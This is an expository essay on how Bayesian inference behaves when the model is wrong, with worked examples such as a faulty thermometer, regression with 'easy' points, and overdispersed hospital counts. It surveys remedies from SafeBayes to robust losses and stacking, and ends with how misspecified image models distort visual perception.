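Suppose a thermometer stands in melting ice. Its readings scatter around 0 degrees with a standard deviation of 1, except that a fault makes one reading in a hundred come out as 100. A learner estimates the temperature by assuming that the readings are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. If the mean is 0, a normal reading has an average logarithmic loss of 1.4, while a faulty one has a loss of about 5,001, as much as 3,500 normal readings combined. This raises the best-fitting mean to 1 degree. After 100 readings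 with one fault among them, the learner's posterior is centred near 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the true temperature is about ten standard deviations from the centre.

If the learner also estimates the spread, it is no longer falsely confident, but its description of the thermometer is strange. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10, although 99 readings in 100 scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

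A Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom has a similar bell shape to the Gaussian but heavier tails. When both are centred at 0, the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most about 6 percentage points. Yet replacing the Gaussian with the Student-t reduces the loss from a faulty reading from 5,001 to 24 and moves the best-fitting centre from 1 degree to less than 0.001. More generally, Jewson notes that slightly changing a model's tails, or removing one outlier, can lead to very different inferences. This is a problem because people seldom know much about the tails, where they have the least data.

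Bayesians traditionally handle outliers with heavy-tailed models, but Jewson cites work on linear regression that found cases where even Student-t tails were too light to remove the outliers' influence. Ignoring outliers is also not always right. The average reading of this thermometer is 1 degree, so the Gaussian model's answer is correct for predicting its readings with the smallest squared error, and wrong only as an estimate of the ice's temperature.

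### When the posterior misses the best available model

In the cases so far, the posterior has at least concentrated on the best-fitting parameter whenever there was only one. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) report experiments in which this fails for one of the most common models in statistics. They call the idea that it holds in general folk wisdom, though many statisticians treat it as a fact about Bayesian inference.

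The task is linear regression, which predicts an outcome $Y$ from a weighted sum of input variables plus Gaussian noise. The learner doesn't know how many inputs matter, so it spreads prior probability over models that use the first $k$ inputs, for $k$ from 0 to 50. Only the first four matter, each with a weight of 0.1. The learner's one false assumption is that the noise has the same variance everywhere. In reality, each data point has an even chance of being ordinary, with a noise variance of 1/20, or "easy", with all inputs and the outcome exactly zero.

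The model with four inputs is the best available in several ways. It contains the true weights, gives the smallest squared error, and, with a noise variance of 1/40, correctly describes the average size of its errors. The easy points lie exactly on the true regression surface, so one would expect them to be harmless.

The posterior moved towards models with far too many inputs. Averaged over the first 100 data points, the learner's squared error was about three times that of the best model, and the learner underestimated this error. It recovered with more data, but recovery took much longer when the experimenters raised the maximum from 50 inputs to 100. In a control experiment with equal noise everywhere, the same learner did very well, and the extra 50 inputs made almost no difference.

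A simpler version used polynomials to fit a flat line at zero. About 50 of the 100 points were easy ones, lying exactly on the line. Adding these points made the fit worse, because the learner's curve swung well away from the line when they were included but fitted it well with the ordinary points alone.

Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that an experiment can't show that a learner with unlimited inputs would never recover, although the trend from 50 to 100 inputs suggests it wouldn't. They also chose the data to cause trouble, and the effect weakens when the easy points are slightly noisy. But they cite work on several real data sets in which a learner that gave the data less weight clearly outperformed standard Bayesian inference, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to contrived examples. It also isn't limited to Bayesian methods, since the longer 2014 version reports severe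 problems for cross-validation and other standard ways of choosing a model.

### A mixture can beat every model in it

This result seems to conflict with a theorem that goes back to Andrew Barron (1998). The theorem guarantees that a Bayesian's predictions, averaged over time, will have a logarithmic loss almost as low as that of the best-fitting parameter, or lower. This holds even for a wrong model, provided that the prior gives enough probability to the neighbourhood of the best fit. In linear regression, a parameter with nearly optimal logarithmic loss also has nearly optimal squared error, so it is puzzling that the learner can do well on logarithmic loss and badly on squared error.

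A Bayesian learner predicts with a mixture, which averages the predictions of many parameters, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The mixture's prediction can differ from that of every individual parameter. In the two-coin example, when the odds are even, the learner's probability of heads is the average of 0.25 and 0.75, which is 0.5, and this is exactly right even though both hypotheses are wrong.

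A class of distributions is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. The class of coins with biases 0.25 and 0.75 isn't convex, because it lacks their equal mixture, the fair coin. The class of Gaussian regression models isn't convex either, since a mixture of two Gaussians with different means can have two humps. Averaging the weights of two linear models does give another linear model, but convexity here requires mixing their predicted distributions.

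Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification bad when some mixture of models in the class is closer to the truth than the best single model, and benign otherwise. In their regression experiment, all the inputs are zero for half the data, and there the mixture predicts outcomes very close to zero, which greatly reduces its logarithmic loss. Its predictions are off for the other half, but the extra loss is smaller than the reduction. The posterior can therefore stay on a collection of poor parameters as long as their mixture predicts well.

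In one run, the mixture's total logarithmic loss stayed below that of the best single model until about the hundredth data point. Under the learner's own model and prior, a lead as large as the one at around 90 points had a probability below $e^{-30}$, or less than one in ten trillion. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a lower logarithmic loss corresponds to a shorter code for the data.

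Standard Bayesian inference therefore did not fail when judged by logarithmic loss. It could be enough for a learner who wants only probabilities for the next outcome, but it is inadequate for one who wants the regression line or a reliable estimate of its error.

### A learner who never recovers

In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford prove that in some problems the failure persists however much data the learner sees. Their learner must predict a yes-or-no label and has an infinite list of classifiers, each of which gives one feature of the item as its prediction. The learner's model assumes that a classifier is equally likely to err on every item, but some items are easy and others hard.

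In one version of the construction, a good classifier errs on 20 per cent of items. Every other classifier guesses at random on the 70 per cent of items that are hard and is correct on the rest, so it errs on 35 per cent of items. After $m$ items, about $0.7m$ of them hard, each of these bad classifiers has a chance of about $2^{-0.7m}$ of having guessed every hard item correctly. The list of classifiers is infinite, so the learner finds one that has made no errors among roughly the first $2^{0.7m}$.

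The prior falls slowly along the list, roughly as one over a classifier's position. In bits, where one bit is a factor of two in probability, the lucky classifier pays about $0.7m$ for its low prior and almost nothing for its perfect record. The good classifier has a high prior but errs on a fifth of the items. That costs it $H(0.2)=0.722$ bits per item, where

$$H(\mu)=-\mu\log_2\mu-(1-\mu)\log_2(1-\mu)$$

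Since 0.7 is less than 0.722, the lucky classifier is the more probable one once $m$ is large, by a factor that grows exponentially. Its errors become apparent with more data, but by then another lucky classifier further down the list has replaced it. A learner who always uses the most probable classifier therefore misclassifies 35 per cent of items however much data arrives, and Grünwald and Langford can bring this close to 36 per cent by adjusting the numbers. The same holds for minimum description length (MDL), a related method that picks the classifier giving the shortest code for the data.

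A full Bayesian learner, which averages over all classifiers, can also fail to get its error rate down to 20 per cent. Grünwald and Langford use a slightly different construction to prove that this learner's error rate can be as high as about 25.9 per cent, but they strongly suspect that it can be just as high as for the other methods.

They also prove that if the best classifier errs at rate $\mu$, a full Bayesian's long-run error rate is at most $H(\mu)$, the binary entropy of $\mu$ in bits. Whenever the Bayesian makes a mistake, it has given the correct label a probability of at most one half, so each mistake adds at least one bit of logarithmic loss. Its total loss can't be much more than that of the best classifier, which is $H(\mu)$ bits per item. If the best classifier errs on 1 per cent of items, the Bayesian errs on at most about 8 per cent in the long run.

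The data themselves aren't to blame, because another method learns the good classifier from the same list and the same prior. It picks the classifier $c$ with the smallest value of

$$\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(c))+\ln m}{2m}}$$

where $P(c)$ is the prior probability. For large $m$, the lucky classifier scores about 0.49 and the good one about 0.20. This method has no model of the noise that could be wrong.

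It is unclear how much this should worry people who use Bayesian classifiers, because the setting is artificial, with infinitely many classifiers that guess independently. Grünwald and Langford also concede that people have mostly applied their way of turning classifiers into probability models to classifiers with real-valued outputs, not yes-or-no ones. With a finite list of classifiers, the learner eventually recovers, but their analysis implies that it performs worse than the rival method when the sample is smaller than the logarithm of the number of classifiers.

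### Do richer models solve the problem?

If the learner considers every bias from 0.25 to 0.75 instead of only two coins, the posterior settles on the true bias, 0.5. This larger class is convex and also contains the truth.

In the regression experiments, making the model richer by adding inputs made matters worse, because the extra inputs gave the learner more ways to exploit the false assumption about noise without correcting it. Letting the noise vary with the inputs would address the mistake, but someone has to suspect it first. The general remedy would be to make the model class convex by adding every mixture of its members. For Gaussian regression this means allowing mixtures with any number of components, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider clearly impractical.

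Making the set of models convex has another drawback for classification. Grünwald and Langford point out that if the learner adds all mixtures of the original models, the posterior will converge on the mixture with the smallest KL divergence. That mixture gives the best probabilities on average, but it may classify more items wrongly than the best of the original classifiers.

Jewson adds that very flexible models take more computation and are harder to interpret than simple ones, and that even some very complex models may be misspecified.

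### Priors that exclude or starve the good models

A rich model class does not help if the prior excludes the parameters that fit best, because the posterior gives no probability to parameters the prior rules out. If a gambler is certain that no coin has a bias above 0.6 and the true bias is 0.7, the gambler's estimate will converge to 0.6, even if the likelihood is defined for every bias.

A prior that gives the truth a small but nonzero probability does less harm when there are only a few parameters. Suppose the gambler assigns a prior probability of one in a million to the true bias, 0.7, and the rest to 0.5. Each toss adds 0.082 on average to the log odds in favour of 0.7, so it takes about 168 tosses to reach even odds, after which the odds in favour of 0.7 grow quickly.

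With infinitely many parameters, the delay can become permanent. The earlier proof relied on the prior giving a fixed probability $m$ to the region near the best fit, so that growing evidence eventually outweighs a small $m$. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman (1986) gave examples in which the model contains the truth but the posterior still fails to converge to it. Grünwald and van Ommen explain that the prior in these examples gives exponentially small probability to the neighbourhood of the truth. Bruinsma, Foong and Turner, in *What Keeps a Bayesian Awake At Night?*, quote Diaconis and Freedman's warning that in high-dimensional problems "arbitrary details of the prior really matter".

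Mildner and colleagues describe an even worse case, in which the prior puts all its probability on distributions with an infinite divergence from the truth. Earlier proofs of convergence don't apply in this case. They also note that even natural-looking priors can fail in this way when the number of parameters is infinite.

Grünwald and Langford proved that when the model is wrong, the posterior can fail to concentrate on the best classifier even if that classifier starts with a prior probability of 99 per cent. If the model were correct, any positive prior on that classifier would be enough for the posterior to concentrate on it.

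## Can a wrong model be detected and its harm limited?

Statisticians can often find where a model is wrong by comparing data simulated from it with the real data. They can also change Bayes' rule to limit the harm, though every change has a drawback. Both practices raise the question of what it means to give a probability to a model that everyone knows is false.

### What does the probability of a false model mean?

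A probability usually expresses how likely a hypothesis is to be true. If someone knows that every hypothesis in a family is false, the axioms of probability require them to give each one a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise that probability above zero. Yet scientists regularly use such families. Vassend (2018), in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, gives the example of a formula that relates air pressure to maximum wind speed in tropical storms. The formula rests on physically impossible assumptions, so no setting of its parameters can make it exactly true.

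One response is to treat the prior as an assumption that a statistician can test along with the rest of the model, rather than as a belief. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) take this view in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, and regard the prior as a way to make estimates less sensitive to chance features of the data.

Vassend treats the prior probability of a hypothesis as a kind of belief that it is the closest to the truth among those considered, rather than that it is true. What counts as close depends on the purpose. Suppose an engineer fits straight lines to the storm data and knows that wind speed changes only slowly with pressure. If the engineer is designing a building to withstand storms, the largest error matters most, and some very steep lines can't be the closest. If only the smallest error mattered, steep lines would deserve a higher probability, because they are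 more likely to cross the true curve somewhere. The engineer should therefore use different priors in the two cases, despite knowing the same facts.

Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, interprets every probability in a Bayesian analysis as conditional on supposing that the model contains the truth. A gambler who gives a coin's bias a 90 per cent chance of being near 0.5 is describing how confident they would be if the tosses were independent and the bias constant, and doesn't have to bet at those odds. The drawback is that someone must still judge how far the model's predictions apply to the real world. Sprenger compares this to an engineer who calculates a cannonball's path without air resistance and has to correct the answer.

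Vassend argues that the two readings are equivalent, because the hypothesis closest to the truth is also the one that is true in the world most similar to ours where the model holds. Niiniluoto (2021) considers this basically correct but says the technical details need correction.

### Bayes' rule as an optimisation

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, take the unknown quantity to be the best-fitting parameter, which can exist even when the model is false. They then treat the posterior as the solution to an optimisation problem. Among all distributions $q$ over the parameter, it is the one that best balances fit to the data against closeness to the prior:

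$$\pi(\theta\mid y)=\arg\min_q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[-\log p(y;\theta)]+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)\Big\}$$

The solution is exactly the posterior from Bayes' rule, because the quantity in braces equals the KL divergence of $q$ from that posterior plus a constant.

Suppose a gambler thinks a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.5, and then sees 7 heads in 10 tosses. Each possible updated belief can be scored by adding the average negative log-likelihood of the tosses under that belief to the belief's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, both in nats. Keeping the prior gives a total of 7.44, and becoming certain of 0.5, which fits the tosses better, gives 7.62. Bayes' rule gives 0.5 a probability of 73 per cent, for a total of 7.32, the lowest possible.

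This derivation doesn't assume that the model is true. It also works with losses other than the logarithmic one. If $\ell(\theta,y_i)$ measures how badly $\theta$ accounts for an observation, the solution is

$$\pi_w(\theta\mid y)\propto\pi(\theta)\,\exp\Big\{-w\sum_i\ell(\theta,y_i)\Big\}$$

This is a generalised posterior, also called a Gibbs posterior. The weight $w$ is needed because a loss has no natural scale. Doubling the loss leaves the best parameter unchanged but makes the posterior narrower. Bissiri and colleagues prove that updating on two batches of data in turn gives the same result as updating on both at once only if the penalty for departing from the prior is the KL divergence.

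Researchers disagree about whether a generalised posterior is a belief. Vassend objects that its prior and likelihood concern different statements. In a coin example, the likelihood comes from the hypothesis that the coin's bias is 0.5, which gives heads a probability. The prior concerns the statement that 0.5 is the best-fitting bias, which does not, so Bayes' formula can't combine the prior and the likelihood. Bissiri and colleagues avoid the formula by arguing from losses. Vassend (2019), in *Justifying the Norms of Inductive Inference*, replies that their argument relies on a decision theory meant for ordinary beliefs and on a narrow class of divergences. Vassend's own derivation allows two rules. One multiplies the prior by a score for the evidence, as Bayes' rule does, while the other adds the score to the prior and can give a poor hypothesis a probability of exactly zero.

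*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) concludes that the generalised Bayes formula updates beliefs only when the loss is logarithmic, and that with any other loss it is a way of choosing among randomised decision rules. Jewson and colleagues, however, expect users to accept bets at the odds a generalised posterior implies. Such bets would be reckless without a well-chosen $w$ because, as Jewson points out, the optimisation doesn't guarantee that the posterior's uncertainty is meaningful.

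### Checking a model against its own simulations

Gelman and Shalizi recommend posterior predictive checks. The statistician fits the model, simulates new data sets $y^{\text{rep}}$ from it, and asks whether the real data look like the simulated ones. The simulations come from

$$p(y^{\text{rep}}\mid y)=\int p(y^{\text{rep}}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid y)\,d\theta$$

A test statistic $T$ summarises the feature of interest, and the check computes the probability that $T(y^{\text{rep}})$ is larger than $T(y)$. A very small probability means the model rarely produces data as extreme as the observed data.

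For example, suppose a hospital counts its emergency patients on 20 nights and finds a mean of 4 and a variance of 10. A statistician models the counts with a Poisson distribution, whose variance always equals its mean. With a flat prior, the posterior for the nightly rate has a mean of 4.05 and a standard deviation of 0.45. The statistician draws a rate from this posterior, simulates 20 counts, and divides their variance by their mean. Over many repetitions, this ratio averages about 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.32. The ratio in the hospital's data is 2.5, and fewer than one simulation in a thousand reaches it.

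The counts are overdispersed, meaning that they vary more than the model allows. This matters for staffing because a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4 implies ten or more patients on about 3 nights a year, while a negative binomial distribution with the same mean and the observed variance of 10 implies about 23.

The Poisson model would have passed a check that compared its mean with the data's, because fitting the rate had already made them agree. Gelman and Shalizi count a passed check in a model's favour only if a wrong model would probably have failed it. They also mention a debate over whether these checks are too weak to be useful. The prior is especially hard to check. *Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis* (2020) explains that a data set usually reflects only one draw from the prior, and nobody observes that draw directly.

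With enough data, almost any model will fail some check. Gelman and Shalizi therefore use checks to learn how a model fails. In one study, Gelman and the political scientist Gary King estimated how redrawing electoral districts affects the bias towards one party. Their first model assumed that redrawing shifts the bias by the same amount everywhere. A graph showed that this assumption didn't fit the data. With a revised model, they found that redrawing mainly brought the bias closer to zero.

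A learner who only compares the posterior probabilities of its own models can't discover that they all fit badly, because those probabilities always sum to one. Suppose a gambler considers only a 0.4 or 0.5 chance of heads and sees 70 heads in 100 tosses. The gambler then favours 0.5 by about 26,000 to 1, but a fair coin gives 70 or more heads only about once in 25,000 such experiments. It takes a check like this second calculation to show that 0.5 also fits badly.

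*Evidence and Elimination* (2025) accepts this limit and describes scientific refutation as a theory's defeat by its rivals. The history of physics suggests that this description is too narrow. Gelman and Shalizi point out that Newtonian physics was clearly in serious trouble by the early twentieth century, before relativity and quantum mechanics were available to replace it. Adding a "none of the above" hypothesis doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how probable it makes the data. Even if someone could work that out, including the hypothesis could change the posterior substantially.

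### Trusting the data less

If a better model isn't available, the simplest repair is to raise the likelihood to a power $w$, the learning rate:

$$\pi_w(\theta\mid y)\propto\pi(\theta)\,p(y;\theta)^w$$

A learning rate of 1 gives the standard posterior, a rate of 0.5 makes two independent observations count as one, and a rate of 0 leaves the prior unchanged.

Bissiri and colleagues suggest several ways to set the weight. One matches the expected loss from a single observation to the information in the prior. For squared error and a Gaussian prior, this gives a weight of $1/(2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the readings. In the earlier example of the thermometer in melting ice, with one faulty reading of 100 among 99 good ones, the observed variance is about 100 instead of the assumed 1, so this weight is equivalent to a learning rate of 0.01. The posterior's standard deviation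 rises from 0.1 to 1, and its 95 per cent interval, from about −1 to 3, contains the true temperature.

However, the posterior is still centred on 1 degree, and it is ten times as wide as the posterior from the 99 good readings alone. After 10,000 readings with 100 faults, the standard deviation would be back at 0.1 and the interval would again exclude 0. The lower rate gives a reasonable range for the best-fitting parameter, but here that parameter isn't the temperature of the ice.

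The learner can also set the rate by deciding how many observations the prior is worth, or by choosing the value that gives intervals the right coverage in repeated samples. These methods may give different rates.

Grünwald and van Ommen developed a method called SafeBayes, which chooses the rate by testing predictions. It starts with a list of candidate rates, such as 1, 1/2 and 1/4. For each rate, the learner goes through the data in order and computes the posterior from the observations so far. It then draws a parameter from this posterior to predict the next observation and records the expected logarithmic loss. SafeBayes picks the rate with the smallest total:

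$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi_w(\cdot\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})}\big[-\log p(y_i;\theta)\big]$$

The usual Bayesian approach averages the parameters' predictions before taking the logarithm. Grünwald and van Ommen found that choosing the learning rate this way tends to give values near 1 and doesn't improve predictions, because a mixture of bad parameters can predict well. In the example with two wrong coins, the even mixture has a loss of 0.693 per toss, while the average loss of the two biases is 0.837. SafeBayes uses the average loss, so it penalises a posterior that is spread over parameters that predict badly on their own.

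In the earlier polynomial experiment, where points lying exactly on a flat line ruined the fit, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 and recovered the line well. Across Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, its squared error was much lower than that of standard Bayesian inference when the model was wrong, and barely higher when the model was right. A chosen rate far below 1 is also a warning, because SafeBayes chooses one only when the standard posterior fails to concentrate.

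SafeBayes takes a lot of computation because it must compute a new posterior for every candidate learning rate and every observation. It also helps little if the only goal is a low logarithmic loss.

Coarsened posteriors, which Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson proposed in 2018, lower the rate as data accumulate. The model describes ideal data, and the learner assumes only that the observed data are close to them. If closeness is measured by KL divergence, and the learner gives the allowed divergence an exponential prior with mean $1/\alpha$, the result is approximately a posterior with the learning rate

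$$w=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+n}$$

The $n$ observations then count as $\alpha n/(\alpha+n)$ observations, always fewer than $\alpha$. With $\alpha=3$, the standard deviation of the thermometer posterior never falls below 0.58, so an interval centred on 1 degree will contain 0 however many readings arrive. But a million readings from a perfect thermometer would also count as about three.

### Why one learning rate isn't enough

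A single learning rate widens or narrows all the intervals by the same factor. Suppose a learner measures the temperatures of two rooms with two thermometers and assumes that both have a noise variance of 1, but the first has a variance of 4. At a rate of 1, the interval for the first room is half as wide as it should be. Lowering the rate to 1/4 corrects that interval, but also doubles the width of the interval for the second room, which was already right.

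With several parameters, the curvature $V$ and the slope variance $J$ from the sandwich formula become matrices. The posterior covariance under learning rate $w$ is $V^{-1}/(nw)$, while the sampling covariance of the estimates is $V^{-1}JV^{-1}/n$. A single learning rate can make these equal only if $J$ is a scalar multiple of $V$.

Other methods correct the whole covariance. Jewson describes one that replaces the log-likelihood with a quadratic expression in its slope. If $m(\theta)$ is the average slope of the log-likelihood over the data, the replacement is essentially

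$$-\frac n2\,m(\theta)^\top J^{-1}\,m(\theta)$$

Near the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$, the slope is approximately $-V(\theta-\hat\theta)$. Substituting this gives a Gaussian posterior with the sandwich covariance, which is correct for every parameter when the sample is large.

The correction requires the learner to estimate $J$ from the data, and this estimate can be wrong in small samples. About 37 per cent of batches of 100 thermometer readings contain no fault. A learner with such a batch would estimate $J$ as about 1 and have no sign that faults occur. The correction also does not move the centre of the posterior, so a batch with one fault still gives an estimate of 1 degree.

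### Using a different loss

The learner can move the estimate back towards 0 by using a loss that limits the influence of outliers. Huber's loss is quadratic for small errors $r$ and linear for large ones:

$$\ell(r)=\begin{cases}r^2/2 & \text{if } |r|\le c\\ c\,|r|-c^2/2 & \text{if } |r|>c\end{cases}$$

With the common choice of $c=1.345$, the faulty reading has a loss of about 134 at a temperature of 0, compared with 5,000 under squared error. It affects the estimate no more than a reading of 1.345 degrees would. With $w=1$, the generalised posterior is centred at about 0.02 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.11, so the learner gets a good estimate with reasonable confidence.

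Huber's loss is less efficient than squared error when the Gaussian model is right. About 18 per cent of good readings lie more than 1.345 standard deviations from the mean, and Huber's loss limits their influence even though they are informative. In large samples, the logarithmic loss of a correct model uses all the information in the data, so giving the observations different weights usually wastes some of that information. To match the precision of 100 good readings under squared error, the learner needs about 105 with Huber's loss and about 157 with absolute error, which gives the median as the estimate.

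Changing the loss also changes the best-fitting parameter. If one in every hundred readings is faulty, the estimate from Huber's loss converges to about 0.02 degrees instead of 0. After a million readings, the learner would again be certain of a wrong value, though the error would be tiny. Jewson also reviews losses based on other divergences, such as the density power divergence, under which an extreme outlier has almost no influence.

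The penalty for departing from the prior can be changed too. Mildner and colleagues study posteriors in which a bounded divergence, such as the total variation distance, replaces the KL divergence. Suppose a gambler's prior rules out biases above 0.6, but the true bias is 0.7. The KL penalty for considering 0.7 is infinite, whereas the total variation penalty is at most 1. Each toss favours 0.7 over 0.6 by 0.022 on average, so about 46 tosses outweigh the penalty. Mildner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the loss, such posteriors converge on the best parameters whatever the prior. Bissiri and colleagues' result implies that the learner then loses the guarantee that updating in batches gives the same answer as updating all at once.

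### Averaging predictions

Someone who mainly wants good predictions doesn't have to settle on one model. Standard Bayesian model averaging weights each model's prediction by its posterior probability, but with enough data nearly all the weight usually goes to one model. Stacking instead chooses the weights whose combined prediction works best. Yuling Yao, Aki Vehtari and colleagues (2018) developed a Bayesian version that maximises

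$$\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sum_k a_k\,p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k)$$

where the weights $a_k$ are non-negative and sum to one, and $y_{-i}$ is the data without observation $i$. Each model must therefore predict observations that it wasn't fitted to.

Suppose a fair coin lands heads 54 times in 100 tosses, and two candidate models fix the probability of heads at 0.25 and 0.75. Model averaging favours the 0.75 model by 6,561 to 1, so it predicts heads with probability almost 0.75. Stacking gives that model a weight of 0.58 and predicts heads with probability 0.54. However, the stacking weight isn't the probability that the model is correct. Stacking can also require refitting every model many times, and its weights can be unreliable when data are scarce.

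McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, apply a similar idea to all the parameters of a model. In its logarithmic form, their posterior is the distribution $Q$ that minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^n\log\int p(y_i;\theta)\,dQ(\theta)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi)$$

The first term in the optimisation form of Bayes' rule is the average loss of the individual parameters, but here it is the loss of their averaged prediction. The two posteriors concentrate on the same parameter if the model is correct, but the new one can remain spread out if the model is wrong, with each parameter's weight reflecting the share of the data it explains best. In the thermometer example, it would put about 99 per cent of its weight near 0 and 1 per cent near 100, given enough readings and a prior that allows those values. This describes the faults much better than any single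 Gaussian.

McLatchie and colleagues argue that this matches how scientists think about uncertainty. Measurements of the universe's expansion disagree with the standard cosmological model, and more measurements of the same kind wouldn't make cosmologists more confident in that model's best-fitting parameters. McLatchie and colleagues also prove that their posterior predicts better than standard and generalised posteriors when the model is wrong. But the learner can't tell from this posterior which part of the spread to take as the temperature of the ice. The posterior's average is still near 1 degree, although most of its weight is near 0.

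The predictively oriented posterior is also hard to compute. It has no simple update for a new observation, and its density has no explicit formula even for simple models. *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (2026) reduces the second difficulty with an approximation whose density can be evaluated at any point and whose error shrinks quickly. The paper applies the method to spatial data, physics simulations and epidemiology.

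### Deciding when the model may be wrong

A decision maker can also keep the posterior unchanged and choose more cautiously. In *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, Van Oosten and Wang (2026) separate how uncertain people are about which model is right from how much they dislike that uncertainty. Their method turns the posterior into a set of predictive models and rates each action by its worst result within the set. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the set is a range of probabilities, which is wider for people who dislike the uncertainty more.

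As the posterior concentrates, this set shrinks to a single model. That makes sense if the truth is among the models considered. But a wrong model's posterior concentrates too, so the method would no longer be cautious even though the model was still wrong. Van Oosten and Wang therefore add a separate safeguard against misspecification, based on the KL divergence.

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent popularised a safeguard of this kind. The decision maker imagines an opponent who can replace the model $p$ with a worse distribution $g$, but who pays a penalty for moving away from $p$. If $L$ is the loss from an action, the action's value is

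$$\max_g\Big\{\mathbb{E}_g[L]-\frac1\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p)\Big\}=\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\lambda L}\big]$$

A larger $\lambda$ represents more fear that the model is wrong. Suppose a model gives a 10 per cent chance of a loss of 10, so the expected loss is 1. With $\lambda=0.1$, the formula gives the risk a value of 1.59, and the opponent chooses a distribution that raises the chance of the loss to 23 per cent. The decision maker would therefore pay 1.5 for full insurance, which is 0.5 more than the expected loss if the model is right. The data don't determine $\lambda$, so people with the same model and evidence can reasonably disagree about whether to buy the insurance.

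## How do errors about image formation become errors of perception?

People can't test and replace the assumptions that their visual systems make about light, surfaces and lenses the way a statistician can test and replace a model. When one of these assumptions is wrong, people may see something that isn't there. Many such errors are harmless, though, because an error about image formation changes what someone perceives only if its effect on the image resembles the effect of a change in the scene.

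### From scene to image and back

An image begins with light falling on a surface, at an angle that depends on the surface's shape. The surface reflects a fraction of the light, called its reflectance. The viewpoint determines which surfaces are visible and where they appear in the image. The eye's optics then focus the light on the retina, more or less sharply.

Computer graphics programs follow these steps to turn a description of a scene into an image. Vision has to solve the inverse problem of recovering the scene from the image. The forward calculation has one answer, but the inverse usually has many. A grey patch in the image can be dark paint in bright light or pale paint in dim light, and a perfect scale model has the same perspective as the full-sized scene. The optics also destroy information. Beck and colleagues point out that nobody can invert the eye's blur, and cite the physicist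 Hermann von Helmholtz, who said he would return an instrument with such defects to the optician.

A Bayesian observer infers a scene from an image using a generative model of images, which can be wrong in several ways. It can leave out a cause, such as shadows, so that the observer will take a shadow for dark paint. It can simplify the physics, for example by treating every surface as matte, so that a highlight looks like a spot of white paint. It can be wrong about the statistics of scenes, as when it includes the assumption that light comes from above but the observer is in a room where all the lamps stand on the floor. It can also be wrong about the sensor, as when someone puts on new glasses and misjudges a step.

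### How a small error shifts the estimate

Suppose an observer wants to estimate one property $s$ of a scene, such as the slant of a surface. The observer assumes that the image is $f(s)$, a list of pixel values, plus Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$. The real image is $y=f(s)+\delta+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise and $\delta$ is the error in the observer's model. With no prior preference, the observer picks the value $\hat s$ that minimizes

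$$\big(y-f(\hat s)\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(y-f(\hat s)\big)$$

If the error is small, $f(\hat s)$ is approximately $f(s)+f'(\hat s-s)$, where $f'$ lists how much each pixel changes when $s$ rises by one unit. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$f'^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big[\delta+\varepsilon-f'(\hat s-s)\big]=0$$

The noise averages out over many images, which leaves an average shift of

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat s]-s\approx\frac{f'^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}{f'^\top\Sigma^{-1}f'}$$

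The numerator measures how closely $\delta$ resembles a change in $s$, with noisy pixels counting for less. The denominator measures how strongly the image responds to $s$. A Gaussian prior would add its precision to the denominator, which reduces this shift but pulls the estimate towards the prior's mean.

Suppose an image has two equally noisy pixels that both brighten by 2 units for each degree of slant. If both pixels are 1 unit brighter in the real image than the model predicts, the slant estimate shifts by half a degree. The estimate doesn't shift if one pixel is 1 unit brighter than predicted and the other is 1 unit darker.

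The harmful error is also harder to detect. Once the observer has shifted the estimate by half a degree, the model fits both pixels perfectly, so comparing the image with the model's prediction does not reveal the error. The harmless error leaves a mismatch the observer could notice.

More pixels don't help if they all share the same error. The observer reports a variance of $1/(f'^\top\Sigma^{-1}f')$. If each pixel has independent noise with a standard deviation of 4 units, the reported standard deviation is 0.2 degrees for 100 pixels and 0.02 degrees for 10,000. The shift in the estimate is half a degree in both cases, so the estimate is 2.5 reported standard deviations from the true slant with 100 pixels and 25 with 10,000. Errors that vary randomly from pixel to pixel do less harm because they average out.

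### A surface with the wrong reflectance

A perfectly matte surface with reflectance $\rho$, slanted by an angle $s$ away from a frontal light, sends back a fraction $\rho\cos s$ of the light. With a reflectance of 0.6 and a slant of 30°, the fraction is 0.52. An observer who assumes a reflectance of 0.8 has to explain the same brightness with a different slant:

$$\cos\hat s=\frac{0.52}{0.8}=0.65,\qquad \hat s\approx 49.5^\circ$$

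The surface seems almost 20° steeper than it is. A larger patch of it would only make the observer more certain.

The formula for small errors overestimates the shift here, giving 24.8°, because the slope of the cosine changes over such a wide range. For an assumed reflectance of 0.62, the formula gives 3.2° and the exact answer is 3.1°.

The same wrong assumption causes larger errors in perceived slant at some slants than at others. With an assumed reflectance of 0.8, a surface slanted by 60° appears slanted by 68°, but one that faces the light directly appears slanted by 41°. Brightness hardly changes with slant when a surface nearly faces the light, so a small error in brightness corresponds to a large error in slant.

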